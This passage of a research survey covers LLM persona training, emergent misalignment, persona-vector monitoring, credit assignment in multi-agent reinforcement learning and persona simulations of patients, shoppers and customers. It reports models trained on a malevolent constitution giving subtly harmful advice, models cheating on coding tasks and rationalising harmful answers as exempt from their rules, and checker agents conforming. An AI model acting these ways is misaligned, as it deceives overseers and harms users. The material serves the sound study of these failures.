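The improvement from introspection in the second row is useful in practice, because a conversation may well contain earlier text in another voice. The results for instructions to drop the persona are harder to interpret. One instruction asks for a neutral tone, and a model that keeps joking gets a high score for ignoring it. Yet the request is reasonable, and OpenAI's framework treats tone as a default that users can change. A developer would want a persona that persists through accidental disruptions but yields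 to legitimate requests, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

The coherence results are clearer. Steering sometimes pushed a model into nonsense. When asked about a claim that doctors use vaccines to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama produced a long string of capitalised and hyphenated words, while the trained one joked about research done in YouTube comments. However, Gemma's 56.5% against prompting has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it may be no better than an even split.

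Maiya and colleagues also ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that only the malevolent one changed the models' abilities notably. For the loving persona and the "flourishing" one, which puts humanity's wellbeing first, no model's average changed by more than 2.5 points, but individual scores changed more. In Qwen, both personas lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, from 54.7% to below 48%. Both also raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 59.5% to at least 70%. An average over the five tests would therefore hide a loss of truthfulness that outweighed the benefit of a kinder assistant.

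### A stable persona can be a bad one

The malevolent persona's constitution tells the assistant to give advice that looks helpful but may mislead or harm. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because it was giving wrong answers on purpose. Qwen's fell only slightly, from 74.1% to 73.5%.

The trained Llama was also subtle. When a user said she'd had enough of her husband, it asked which parts of the marriage felt most suffocating and whether anything justified continuing it. Maiya and colleagues contrast this reply, which could pass for sympathy, with the openly dangerous advice of a GPT-4o model from other research, which suggested hiring a hitman. The tests of persistence and coherence averaged over all 11 personas, including the saboteur and the flatterer, so a high score shows only that training worked. Because consistency makes a harmful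 assistant more effective, the researchers restrict access to the malevolent model's weights.

### How narrow training can change the whole character

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, without giving it a malevolent constitution. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model learned different behaviour from almost the same text when the text implied a different intention.

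A common explanation is that a malicious or sarcastic author is more likely than a competent assistant to write code with hidden security flaws. On this account, training on such code makes the model more like that author in general, so it also gives bad advice on unrelated topics such as marriage.

Persona vectors offer one way to look for such a shift inside a model. A different Chen and colleagues from those behind *From Persona to Personalization* introduced them in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

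$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. (Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis by a similar subtraction.) Developers can also use the vector to monitor whether fine-tuning is moving the model towards a trait such as sycophancy. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, and combined them. Someone has to think of a trait before making a vector for it, and developers teaching a model to write code might not think to check for malice.

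*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the cause without choosing a trait in advance, and reports several "misaligned persona" features, patterns of activation that drive the bad behaviour. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening these features made the model more or less misaligned. The misalignment also arose during reinforcement learning, so it isn't limited to SFT, and a little fine-tuning on harmless data could reverse it.

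Newer work strengthens the causal case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning and are shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. When and where the directions are removed matters. Editing the weights after fine-tuning didn't remove the tendency, and removing the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations left misalignment at 26.6%.

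Harmful fine-tuning can do more than make a model malicious. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that it strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model may also become worse at keeping characters distinct. If so, pushing the model back towards the assistant persona would repair only part of the damage, and a role-playing agent built on it might still portray its characters less distinctly.

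### Do good traits spread and last?

Training on good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They compared the result with a model given the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained on the mixed data scored higher on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly lower on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

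In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations from other fields. On impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The trait-trained model (the one with conversations from many fields) also kept more of its good behaviour after the researchers fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers. Because both models had reinforcement learning, the comparison shows the value of the new data and rewards, but not whether SFT or DPO on the same conversations would have done as well.

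What a model learns from such data also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended character, then fine-tuned them on identical data. The models could end up with different values. This resembles the security course, where context also changed what the model learned.

Later rewards for bad behaviour may undo character training. After character training, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for breaking the constitution's rules, either by answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way or by cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models were slower to start answering the harmful requests, but eventually did so nearly as often as the original model. They also learned to cheat on the coding tasks, though they cheated less than the original model on written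 tasks unlike those in training.

Character training did change how the models explained themselves. In more than nine out of ten harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The original model, trained with the same rewards, did this in about a third of its harmful answers. A developer who reads the reasoning could mistake these arguments for conscientiousness.

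Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, which seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' results. But the reasons were unusual, since one constitution justified avoiding harm by appealing to America's interests, and the later training directly rewarded breaking the rules. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning that wasn't designed to reward violations. Flawed rewards can encourage violations by accident, as when a coding task lets a model pass by cheating, so a developer has to test the assistant's character again after training it on other skills.

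## How do agents learn to keep a working role in a team?

In a team of agents, one may plan, another write code, and a third check it. Reinforcement learning can make such teams far more successful if it compares each agent's work with other attempts at the same job from the same starting point. Researchers seldom measure whether the agents then keep to their own jobs, so this is much less clear.

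### What losing a role looks like

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven popular systems into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. One type, "disobey role specification", made up 1.5% of the failures. For example, in ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive. A better role specification raised the success rate by 9.4%, so role violations may matter more than their share of failures suggests, though that share and a gain in success rate aren't directly comparable.

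MAST also has separate types for related failures, such as ignoring another agent's input or withholding information. A tester that finds a bug and doesn't report it has also failed in its role. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to teams whose agents act for different people or organisations and hold private information. In such a team, however, an agent's role may include keeping a client's secret.

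Agents can also give up an assigned point of view. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), agents with assigned nationalities debated in groups. About once in every 2,000 interactions, an agent claimed a different nationality, usually just after another speaker had mentioned a nationality that nobody in the group had been assigned. A simple automatic check detected these claims and may have missed subtler cases. Some agents ended the debate with opinions they hadn't held before it and nobody had expressed during it. Agents also conformed to the group, as people do.

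Conformity is the more serious problem for a working team. An agent assigned to check the others' work fails in that role if it drops a correct objection because they disagree, even if it still introduces itself as the checker. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that conformity varied with the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority, and that stronger personas showed promise in reducing it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed group attempts at tasks such as coding and medical questions. Most of the failures came from uncorrected errors or a bad consensus, and many appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers.

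### Which agent earned the reward?

Suppose a planner writes a plan and a coder turns it into a program. The team earns 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO compares four attempts at the same task:

| Attempt | Plan | Program | Team reward | Advantage for both agents | Team reward plus plan score | Planner's new advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Faulty | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
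| 2 | Sound | Works | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 3 | Flawed | Faulty | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4 | Flawed | Works | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

With only the shared reward, training discourages the sound plan in attempt 1 as strongly as the flawed one in attempt 3, and it reinforces the flawed plan in attempt 4. This is the credit assignment problem. If sound plans lead to working programs more often than flawed ones, these errors average out over many attempts, but learning is slow. For example, the GRPO training in *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for teams without a central coordinator, samples eight attempts at a task and applies each attempt's advantage to all the decisions made during it.

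In the last two columns, the planner also earns 1 for a sound plan. Training then no longer discourages the plan in attempt 1, but it doesn't reinforce it either, because the team still failed.

The coder's programs need to be compared with others written from the same plan, so that the coder is penalised for its own mistakes. If four programs follow the sound plan and only the last one works, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each faulty program then has an advantage of −0.58, and the working one has an advantage of +1.73.

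Deciding what counts as a sound plan may be harder than testing a program. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) avoids this by calculating each role's credit from the team reward. The credit reflects an agent's marginal influence, which is how much its contribution changed the result. For example, if a team succeeds 60% of the time with a plan and 20% without it, the plan adds 40 percentage points to the success rate. GRPO and similar algorithms can use this credit directly, without a value network or repeated reruns of the task.

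But neither a team reward nor a measure of influence keeps an agent in its role. If the planner writes the whole program into its plan and the coder copies it, the team may succeed more often, and the planner will have a very large influence on the coder. To discourage this, the reward would have to penalise the planner for doing the coder's work.

### Comparing like with like

GRPO's baseline assumes that all the replies in a group answer the same prompt. A planner's prompt contains the task and the planner's instructions, while the coder's contains different instructions and the finished plan. Suppose two plans earn 0.8 and 0.6, and two programs earn 0.4 and 0.2. If all four are in one group, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training would reinforce the worse plan and discourage the better program, only because plans tend to score higher. If plans and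 programs are grouped separately, the better plan and the better program each get +1, and the other two get −1.

The same problem arises between turns. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coder and a tester that revise their work over several turns. By the second turn, the coder's prompt includes the code and tests from the first, which differ between attempts. If training runs four complete attempts side by side, no two second-turn prompts match. Each reply is then the only one in its group, so its reward minus the group's mean is always zero.

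Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO, groups replies by agent and turn:

1. When an agent's turn comes, it writes four candidate replies to the same prompt.
2. The trainer scores all four and calculates their advantages within that group.
3. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the agent's actual move, and the next agent continues from there.
4. After the attempts are finished, the trainer updates the model or models with the collected groups.

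The reward for agent $i$ at turn $t$ combines a team score with a score for the agent's own job:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{local}}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. The team score is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local score is the pass rate of its own code, while the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. A tester could therefore get a full local score by writing tests so easy that almost any program passes them. The team score can discourage this only if it differs between the four candidate sets of tests, because GRPO subtracts any reward they have in common.

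Another drawback of continuing from the best candidate is that the next agent mostly practises on better work than it will receive in real use, where nobody picks the best of four using trusted tests. A coder that trains on good plans may not learn to cope with poor ones.

Researchers haven't settled on this form of grouping. *Compositional RL* (2026) pools the trained model's outputs from several attempts at a question, even if they come from different points in the collaboration. It updates the model only on text the model wrote, because training on a partner's text would teach it to imitate the partner.

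### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained teams of two agents on puzzles, programming and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3 8B solved. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Plan-Path requires finding a route across a grid.

| Method | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CodeContests (programming) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
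| Single agent | 9.0 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| Team, prompts only | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 |
| Team, GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, one shared policy | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 50.0 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, one policy per role | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 |

The untrained team is the fairest baseline, because teams had tools or extra turns that the single agent lacked. Plain GRPO made the team worse at programming and mathematics, while AT-GRPO improved it on all five tests. But plain GRPO matched AT-GRPO on Plan-Path, and AT-GRPO's gain on CodeContests was only half a point. The near-perfect Sokoban score also depends on the larger model, since Qwen3 1.7B solved at most 11.5% of the puzzles after the same training.

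Zhao and colleagues also compare AT-GRPO with the earlier methods MAPoRL, CURE and MARFT. MAPoRL trains several agents that debate in identical roles. It raised Phi-3-mini's score on school mathematics problems from 65.0% to 81.0%. The team of agents in Zhao and colleagues' study scored 84.4% before training and 88.7% after. The researchers attribute this lead to the agents' different roles, but one agent could also use tools, which may explain the lead just as well.

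CURE trains one model as both coder and tester. On CodeContests, it raised Qwen2.5 7B from 22.8% to 25.9%, while AT-GRPO raised its team from 30.3% to 34.2%. The gains from training are similar, so most of AT-GRPO's lead comes from letting the agents revise their work over several turns. The comparison with MARFT, in which each agent takes only one turn, is similar. In mathematics, MARFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder 3B from 76.8% to 78.7%, while AT-GRPO raised its team from 84.4% to 87.1%.

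### One model for the team or one for each role?

With a shared policy, the same model plays every role, and only the prompt changes between roles. Every agent's experience updates the same weights. With one policy per role, each agent has its own copy of the model, which learns only from that role's data. The copies can specialise more, but they can't learn from each other's experience. Zhao and colleagues' system gives each copy its own GPUs.

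Zhao and colleagues conclude that whether agents should share a policy or have separate ones depends on the task. They argue that separate policies suit programming, where writing code and writing tests are very different jobs. In mathematics, both agents have to reason, so each can benefit from the other's data.

The smaller model's results partly support this. With Qwen3 1.7B, separate policies scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on the three programming tests, while the shared policy scored higher on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, by 39.6% to 35.2%. But with Qwen3 8B, separate policies had their largest leads in mathematics, with 57.0% against 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.0% against 35.2% on AIME 2025. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so these are leads of roughly one or two problems, and a developer can't draw a firm rule from these results.

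### High marks for accusing everyone

A separate reward for each role helps only if it measures how well the agent does that role's job. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single agent for one role in Avalon, a game with hidden identities. In its version, three Good players and two Evil players go on quests, which the Evil players can sabotage. The Evil players know everyone's side, but the Good players know only their own. The agent plays a Good investigator who must name the two Evil players among the other four, using the record of the quests and the players' discussions.

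The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic games with SFT, then with GRPO using five equally weighted rewards. Four of the rewards reached their maximum during training and no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones. Two of those four could reach their maximum even if the agent hadn't identified the Evil players. One checked that the agent had considered whether each player was Good or Evil and made a choice, right or wrong. The other gave full marks if every suspicion level was valid and both Evil players had a high one, even if the Good players did too.

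Saad and colleagues replaced these two rewards and tightened the format check. The new rewards check whether each choice is correct and whether the Evil players are under more suspicion than the Good ones. The scoring rules show how much an investigator could earn by accusing all four players and giving them the same extreme level of suspicion:

| What the reward checks | Original rewards | Revised rewards |
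|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | 1 |
| Good or Evil choices | 1 | 0.5 |
| Suspicion levels | 1 | 0.5 |
| Depth of reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Final accusation (F1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total out of 5 | 4.67 | 3.67 |

Under the original rewards, the correct answer scored only 0.33 points more than accusing everyone. Models trained with them named about three players per round on average, though only two were Evil. On 25 unseen games, GRPO with the original rewards lowered the share of games in which the model named exactly the right pair, from 36.0% after SFT to 33.3%. With the revised rewards, GRPO raised it from 38.7% to 64.0%. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the worst run with the revised rewards (60%) beat the best with the original ones (44%).

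The improvement didn't fully carry over to 20 games played by people. The models trained with the revised rewards identified the right pair in 40.0% of those games, the same as the untrained model, although their accusations over all rounds were more accurate. The revised rewards removed a shortcut, but the models may still have learned patterns specific to the synthetic games.

### Do trained agents stay in their roles?

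The human games also measure role-keeping directly, which is rare. With a minimal prompt, the trained investigators named themselves as Evil in 3 to 15 of the 82 rounds, depending on the model. The investigator is always Good and is told so, so these models had clearly lost track of their role. The scoring program deleted these accusations, so they didn't lower the results. With a fuller prompt that marked the investigator's own messages, no model accused itself. Luo and Laban's message labels had a similar effect on agents that took over their partner's role.

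Zhao and colleagues' swap test is the closest measure of role learning in teams. They trained two Qwen3 1.7B agents together on Plan-Path, with a separate policy for each role, and the team solved 96% of the tasks. When the two policies exchanged roles, the team solved only 6%. Agents trained separately and then combined solved 16%, so the joint training taught them to work with each other.

The swap shows that the two policies had become different, but not that each kept to its assigned job. It could have been just as damaging if one agent had taken over most of the other's work. Zhao and colleagues also read the agents' conversations and found a sensible division of labour, in which one agent wrote search algorithms while the other checked the results and gave the final moves. This is better evidence that the agents kept their roles, though it doesn't measure how often they departed from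 them.

Zhao and colleagues also found that trained teams needed fewer turns in programming and mathematics, and took this as evidence of closer collaboration. In those tasks, the conversation ends when the agents agree, so fewer turns could also mean that a checker gives in sooner. The rise in accuracy makes that unlikely to be the main explanation.

A more direct test would apply MAST's role category to transcripts from before and after training. It could also count specific violations, such as plans that contain finished code or tests rewritten to fit a faulty program. Which agent did the work may not matter on a programming benchmark, but it matters a great deal when the division of roles is a safeguard, such as when a company relies on one agent to check another's code independently.

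## How consistent are personas in specialised uses?

In specialised uses, a persona can be very consistent but still inaccurate. A simulated patient may give nearly the same answers in fifty conversations yet be much sicker than the person it is based on. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and benchmarks, and very little from deployed agents.

### Shopping

Researchers can test a simulated shopper by comparing its next action with the real shopper's. In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to predict a particular person's next action on Amazon. Their benchmark contains 5,856 actions from 527 recorded sessions by 49 people. Each person's persona comes from surveys and interviews and covers background, personality and shopping preferences. The model receives the persona, the current web page and the session so far, then writes a reason for the next action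 and the action itself, which is a click, typed text or leaving the site.

The model receives a verifiable reward only when its prediction matches the real action in every detail, including the button clicked or the exact words typed. It also receives a smaller reward for correct formatting. Because 86% of the actions are clicks, Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for harder predictions. The multiplier is 2,000 for typed text, 1,000 for most clicks, and 1 for leaving the site or clicking on reviews or the search button.

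These multipliers probably matter less than their size suggests. GRPO compares several predictions of the same action, so every correct prediction in a group has the same multiplier. If one of four predictions is correct and the other three earn the same lower reward, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its multiplier is 1 or 1,000.

With reinforcement learning alone, the model never predicted that a shopper would leave, although 40 of the 902 test actions were departures. It predicted typing only four times, though shoppers typed 76 times. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. Another, simpler problem is that reinforcement learning can't reward an action the model never predicts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the recorded sessions made the model more likely to predict the rare actions, so reinforcement learning could then reward them.

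The table gives the percentage of actions predicted exactly and an F1 score for predicting whether a session ended in a purchase or a departure.

| Training | Action, with persona | Action, without | Outcome, with persona | Outcome, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.32 | 10.20 | 41.11 | 35.88 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.72 | 26.27 | 40.51 | 32.46 |
| SFT | 35.14 | 35.37 | 75.85 | 60.95 |
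| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 39.58 | 37.80 | 79.45 | 59.73 |

(Another table in the paper gives SFT's outcome score as 66.29.) For the best model, the persona improved exact predictions by 1.78 percentage points, or 16 of the 902 actions. It improved predictions of the outcome much more. Knowing that someone is careful with money apparently helps little in predicting which button she will click next, but more in predicting whether she will buy.

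When Wang and colleagues gave the best model other shoppers' personas, its exact accuracy fell to 28.94% and its outcome score to 48.41, both well below its results with no persona. The model therefore does use the persona, and a wrong one is worse than none. But it may not have learned how traits such as thrift affect shopping. If the same 49 people appear in both the training and test sessions, the model could be using the persona to identify a shopper and recall that person's habits. Testing it on new shoppers would show which it is doing.

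*Shop-R1* (2025), an earlier method that didn't use personas, also gained from reinforcement learning, with 27.72% exact matches compared with 16.76% for SFT. But Customer-R1 gets six actions in ten wrong, even though each prediction starts from the shopper's real history. The test of Customer-R1 doesn't show whether a simulated shopper would stay in character throughout a session in which it chose every action.

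### Customer service and negotiation

Companies also use simulated customers to train sales and service agents, but these customers tend to give in too easily. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to play customers who defend their interests when a company's agent calls.

Each customer has a fixed profile and a changing one. The fixed profile covers background, personality, manner of speaking and daily life. For example, one customer is a gentle, meticulous nurse in Xi'an with 25 years of service. The changing profile holds what the customer remembers about the matter at hand, what they want from the call, and their current levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. The model updates the changing profile on every turn, so a customer can lose patience without contradicting their fixed profile.

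Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. One reward checked the format, including whether the reasoning was long enough. The other averaged scores for consistency with the profile, reasoning quality, agreement between the reasoning and the reply, and negotiation skill.

The evidence comes from simulation. GPT-4o scored 120 whole conversations and 220 replies to agents that used tricks such as false deadlines and hidden fees.

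| Model | Role authenticity | Progress towards goals | Persona fidelity when tricked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 85.24 | 37.88 | 57.73 |
| UserLM-R1 8B, SFT only | 90.29 | 39.42 | 66.84 |
| UserLM-R1 8B | 92.25 | 45.96 | 69.66 |
| UserLM-R1 32B | 95.21 | 57.46 | 80.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.29 | 46.92 | 66.92 |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement in playing the role came before reinforcement learning, which mainly made the customer better at pursuing its goals. Three human evaluators preferred the 32B model with reinforcement learning in 55 conversations and the version without it in 33, with 32 ties. Zhang and colleagues claim that the 32B model also did consistently better than DeepSeek-R1, but it won 44 whole conversations and lost 48, and its advantage was in handling tricks.

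Resisting a trick isn't always realistic for a simulated customer. In one test, the customer is an enthusiastic man who works in e-commerce, and the agent offers him a 999-yuan deal for 99 yuan if he takes one of the last two places before midnight. The customer simulated by UserLM-R1 suspected a scam, while those simulated by the four other models accepted. Zhang and colleagues argue that the customer's professional knowledge should outweigh his enthusiasm, which is reasonable for this character. However, they chose the profiles to suit the tricks, aiming the false deadlines at people who fear missing out. Some of those people would fall for the trick in real life, but the reward for negotiation skill favours resisting it.

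### Simulated patients

Professionals have checked simulated patients more than personas in other specialised uses. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) created 60 consultations about a chronic cough or diabetes. Physicians played the clinician in 48 of them, and GPT-4 Turbo played both sides in the other 12. Three physicians, all investigators in the study, rated every consultation and gave the dialogue an average of 4.7 out of 6 for authenticity.

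The patients had assigned preferences, such as avoiding tests or saving money. With GPT-4 Turbo as the patient, the raters recognised the intended preferences in 20 to 47 of 48 conversations. In 31% of their ratings they noted that the patient was too agreeable, in 19% that the clinician's suggestions convinced it too easily, and in 18% that it wasn't put off by a poor clinician. The last two problems are milder forms of the instant cure seen in simulated therapy patients.

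Those patients ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old. More recent simulators have done well with clinicians:

- In *DischargeBench* (2026), which simulates patients about to leave hospital, physicians approved the patient in at least 91% of their ratings on each of five criteria. They disagreed most often about personality, in 8% of ratings.
- In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited simulated visits to a general practitioner, including patients who were disoriented or remembered their history badly. They gave persona adherence over the whole dialogue a score of 87.5 and largely agreed with each other.
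- In *TherapyGym* (2026), one person matched 40 therapy conversations to ten patient profiles and got all 40 right.

A simulated patient can be easy to recognise without being accurate. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) tested this with five published cases for which the real patients' scores on an eating disorder questionnaire are known. Six models played each patient and filled in the same questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 6. Their prompts left out the real scores.

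The models were very stable. In five of the six, repeated runs of the same patient typically varied by only 2–4%, and 30% of the questions across all conditions got the same answer in every run. But the models overstated severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. They scored the most severe case (real score 5.25) roughly correctly, but put the mildest (real score 2.64) between 4.08 and 5.37.

Haase and colleagues trace the error to a stereotype. The models varied behaviour such as food restriction between patients, but gave nearly all of them the maximum score for body dissatisfaction. Giving the models a full case history instead of a list of diagnosis, weight and symptom frequencies hardly changed the scores. Over nine exchanges with a neutral listener, the symptoms portrayed by four of the five models became slightly more severe, whereas the ADHD symptoms of Leins and colleagues' simulated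 student faded. Haase and colleagues relied on questionnaires and LLM raters, so their study doesn't show what a clinician would have noticed.

A matching test like TherapyGym's can't detect this error, since exaggerated symptoms make a patient easier to identify. Accurate facts don't guarantee fidelity either. In *MentalHospital* (2026), three clinicians rated simulated psychiatric patients without knowing how each had been built. Patients whose model was given only the medical record had reasonably accurate facts but scored poorly for fidelity.

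One pilot study suggests that severity can be controlled. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), clinicians held 20 spoken interviews with virtual patients and gave them scores close to the symptom profiles set in advance. Haase and colleagues withheld severity scores from their models. Stating how severe each symptom is may reduce the exaggeration, though nobody has compared the two approaches on the same patients.

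### Medical personas for clinical models

Developers also give models clinician personas, hoping that a model told it is a doctor will reason like one. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models with one-sentence personas, such as an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. In a benchmark of past cases, the models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department.

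The medical personas raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points for 201 routine cases. The paper's abstract describes the gains and losses as comparable. The effect probably differed because the personas made the models recommend emergency care more often, which helps when emergencies are common and hurts when they are rare.

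The models kept to their persona and applied an emergency doctor's habits to patients who needed a family doctor. Holding the persona more firmly could have made the results worse. Abdullahi and colleagues didn't test a family doctor persona, which might have suited the routine cases better.

Describing the doctor as cautious or bold didn't reliably control how often the model recommended emergency care. In the largest model, the "cautious" emergency physician recommended it in 72% of cases and the "bold" one in 69%. In another model the order was reversed, with 85% for the cautious physician and 87% for the bold one.

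Relying on human preference could have hidden the problem. Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper compared replies to patients' questions written with and without a medical persona. Where they were at least 50% confident, they judged the medical persona's reply safer in 77.5% of cases. That sample was skewed towards clear answers because it included only cases where three LLM judges had agreed. When the clinicians compared the reasoning behind decisions about where to send patients, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements.

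### Students and tutors

A model simulating a student has to avoid using anything the real student hasn't learned, and a model acting as a tutor has to withhold the answer. Both are difficult when the model can solve the problem itself.

Abdulhai and colleagues' trained student personas scored almost perfectly on consistency, but the scores mainly reflect whether the student kept to a preferred way of learning. A student who likes stories can keep asking for them while showing knowledge far beyond elementary school. Training could even make this worse, as it did with RAIDEN-R1, whose characters became less likely to stay within the limits of their knowledge.

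Researchers could better test the simulated student by quizzing it before and after each lesson on topics the tutor did and didn't teach. Its scores should rise only on the taught topics, and should stay below perfect. They could test the tutor by counting how often it gives the solution before the student has made an attempt, then checking whether the student can solve a similar problem alone. The second step matters because a tutor that never gives answers could keep its role perfectly and still teach nothing. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't run either test, so their results don't show whether such students and tutors can do their jobs.

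### Film characters

In entertainment, characters sometimes have to change how they behave to stay in character. A joker who keeps joking while giant spiders attack is consistent with his profile but not very believable. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call adapting to the situation "situational consistency" and train a 7B vision-language model to achieve it.

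The model watches a film clip, describes what it sees, reasons about the situation, then speaks as the character. The roughly 34,000 examples come from 37 films and pair original dialogue with new dialogue that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for the same scenes.

GRPO used four separate rewards. One checks the format, one compares the description with the video frames, and one compares the spoken line with a reference line. The fourth measures how much the description and reasoning $z$ help a frozen model predict the reference line $d$ in context $x$:

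$$r = \ell(d \mid x, z) - \ell(d \mid x) - L_{\text{copy}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability of the line's tokens. If $z$ raises it from −2.0 to −1.6 and the copying penalty $L_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.1, the reward is 0.3. The reward follows the same principle as CogDual's main reward but adds protection against copying. Before calculating the gain, Wang and colleagues remove reasoning sentences that copy the model's own spoken line, and the penalty further discourages copying.

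On their benchmark, the score for fitting both the persona and the situation rose from 65.05 in the original model to 66.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 70.37 after reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 71.01 without this training, and GPT-5 scored 79.01. Naturalness also rose, from 71.71 to 74.78, so greater consistency didn't make the character sound less human here. These results come from one training run with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and some of the reference lines reflect Gemini's version of the character.

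### An agent that ran a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers.

At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April and inventing an explanation involving an April Fools' joke. Anthropic couldn't say exactly why the episode began or ended.

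Claudius kept its role as a shopkeeper throughout but temporarily stopped identifying as an AI. The models in Ding and colleagues' long coding sessions mostly still identified themselves correctly, so those tests did little to predict this kind of failure. But Claudius's lapse was a single episode in one trial, which isn't enough to tell how common such failures are.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer Claude models, better tools and stricter procedures, and a second agent acted as its manager. Business improved considerably, but the two agents still sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which was unrelated to their jobs. Because Anthropic made all these changes at once, the better results can't be attributed to a more stable persona.

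### Does a more consistent persona give better results?

Users of these systems care less about the persona than about the results it is meant to produce, such as better tutoring or more accurate forecasts. No published study seems to have varied consistency alone and measured its effect on such results with human participants.

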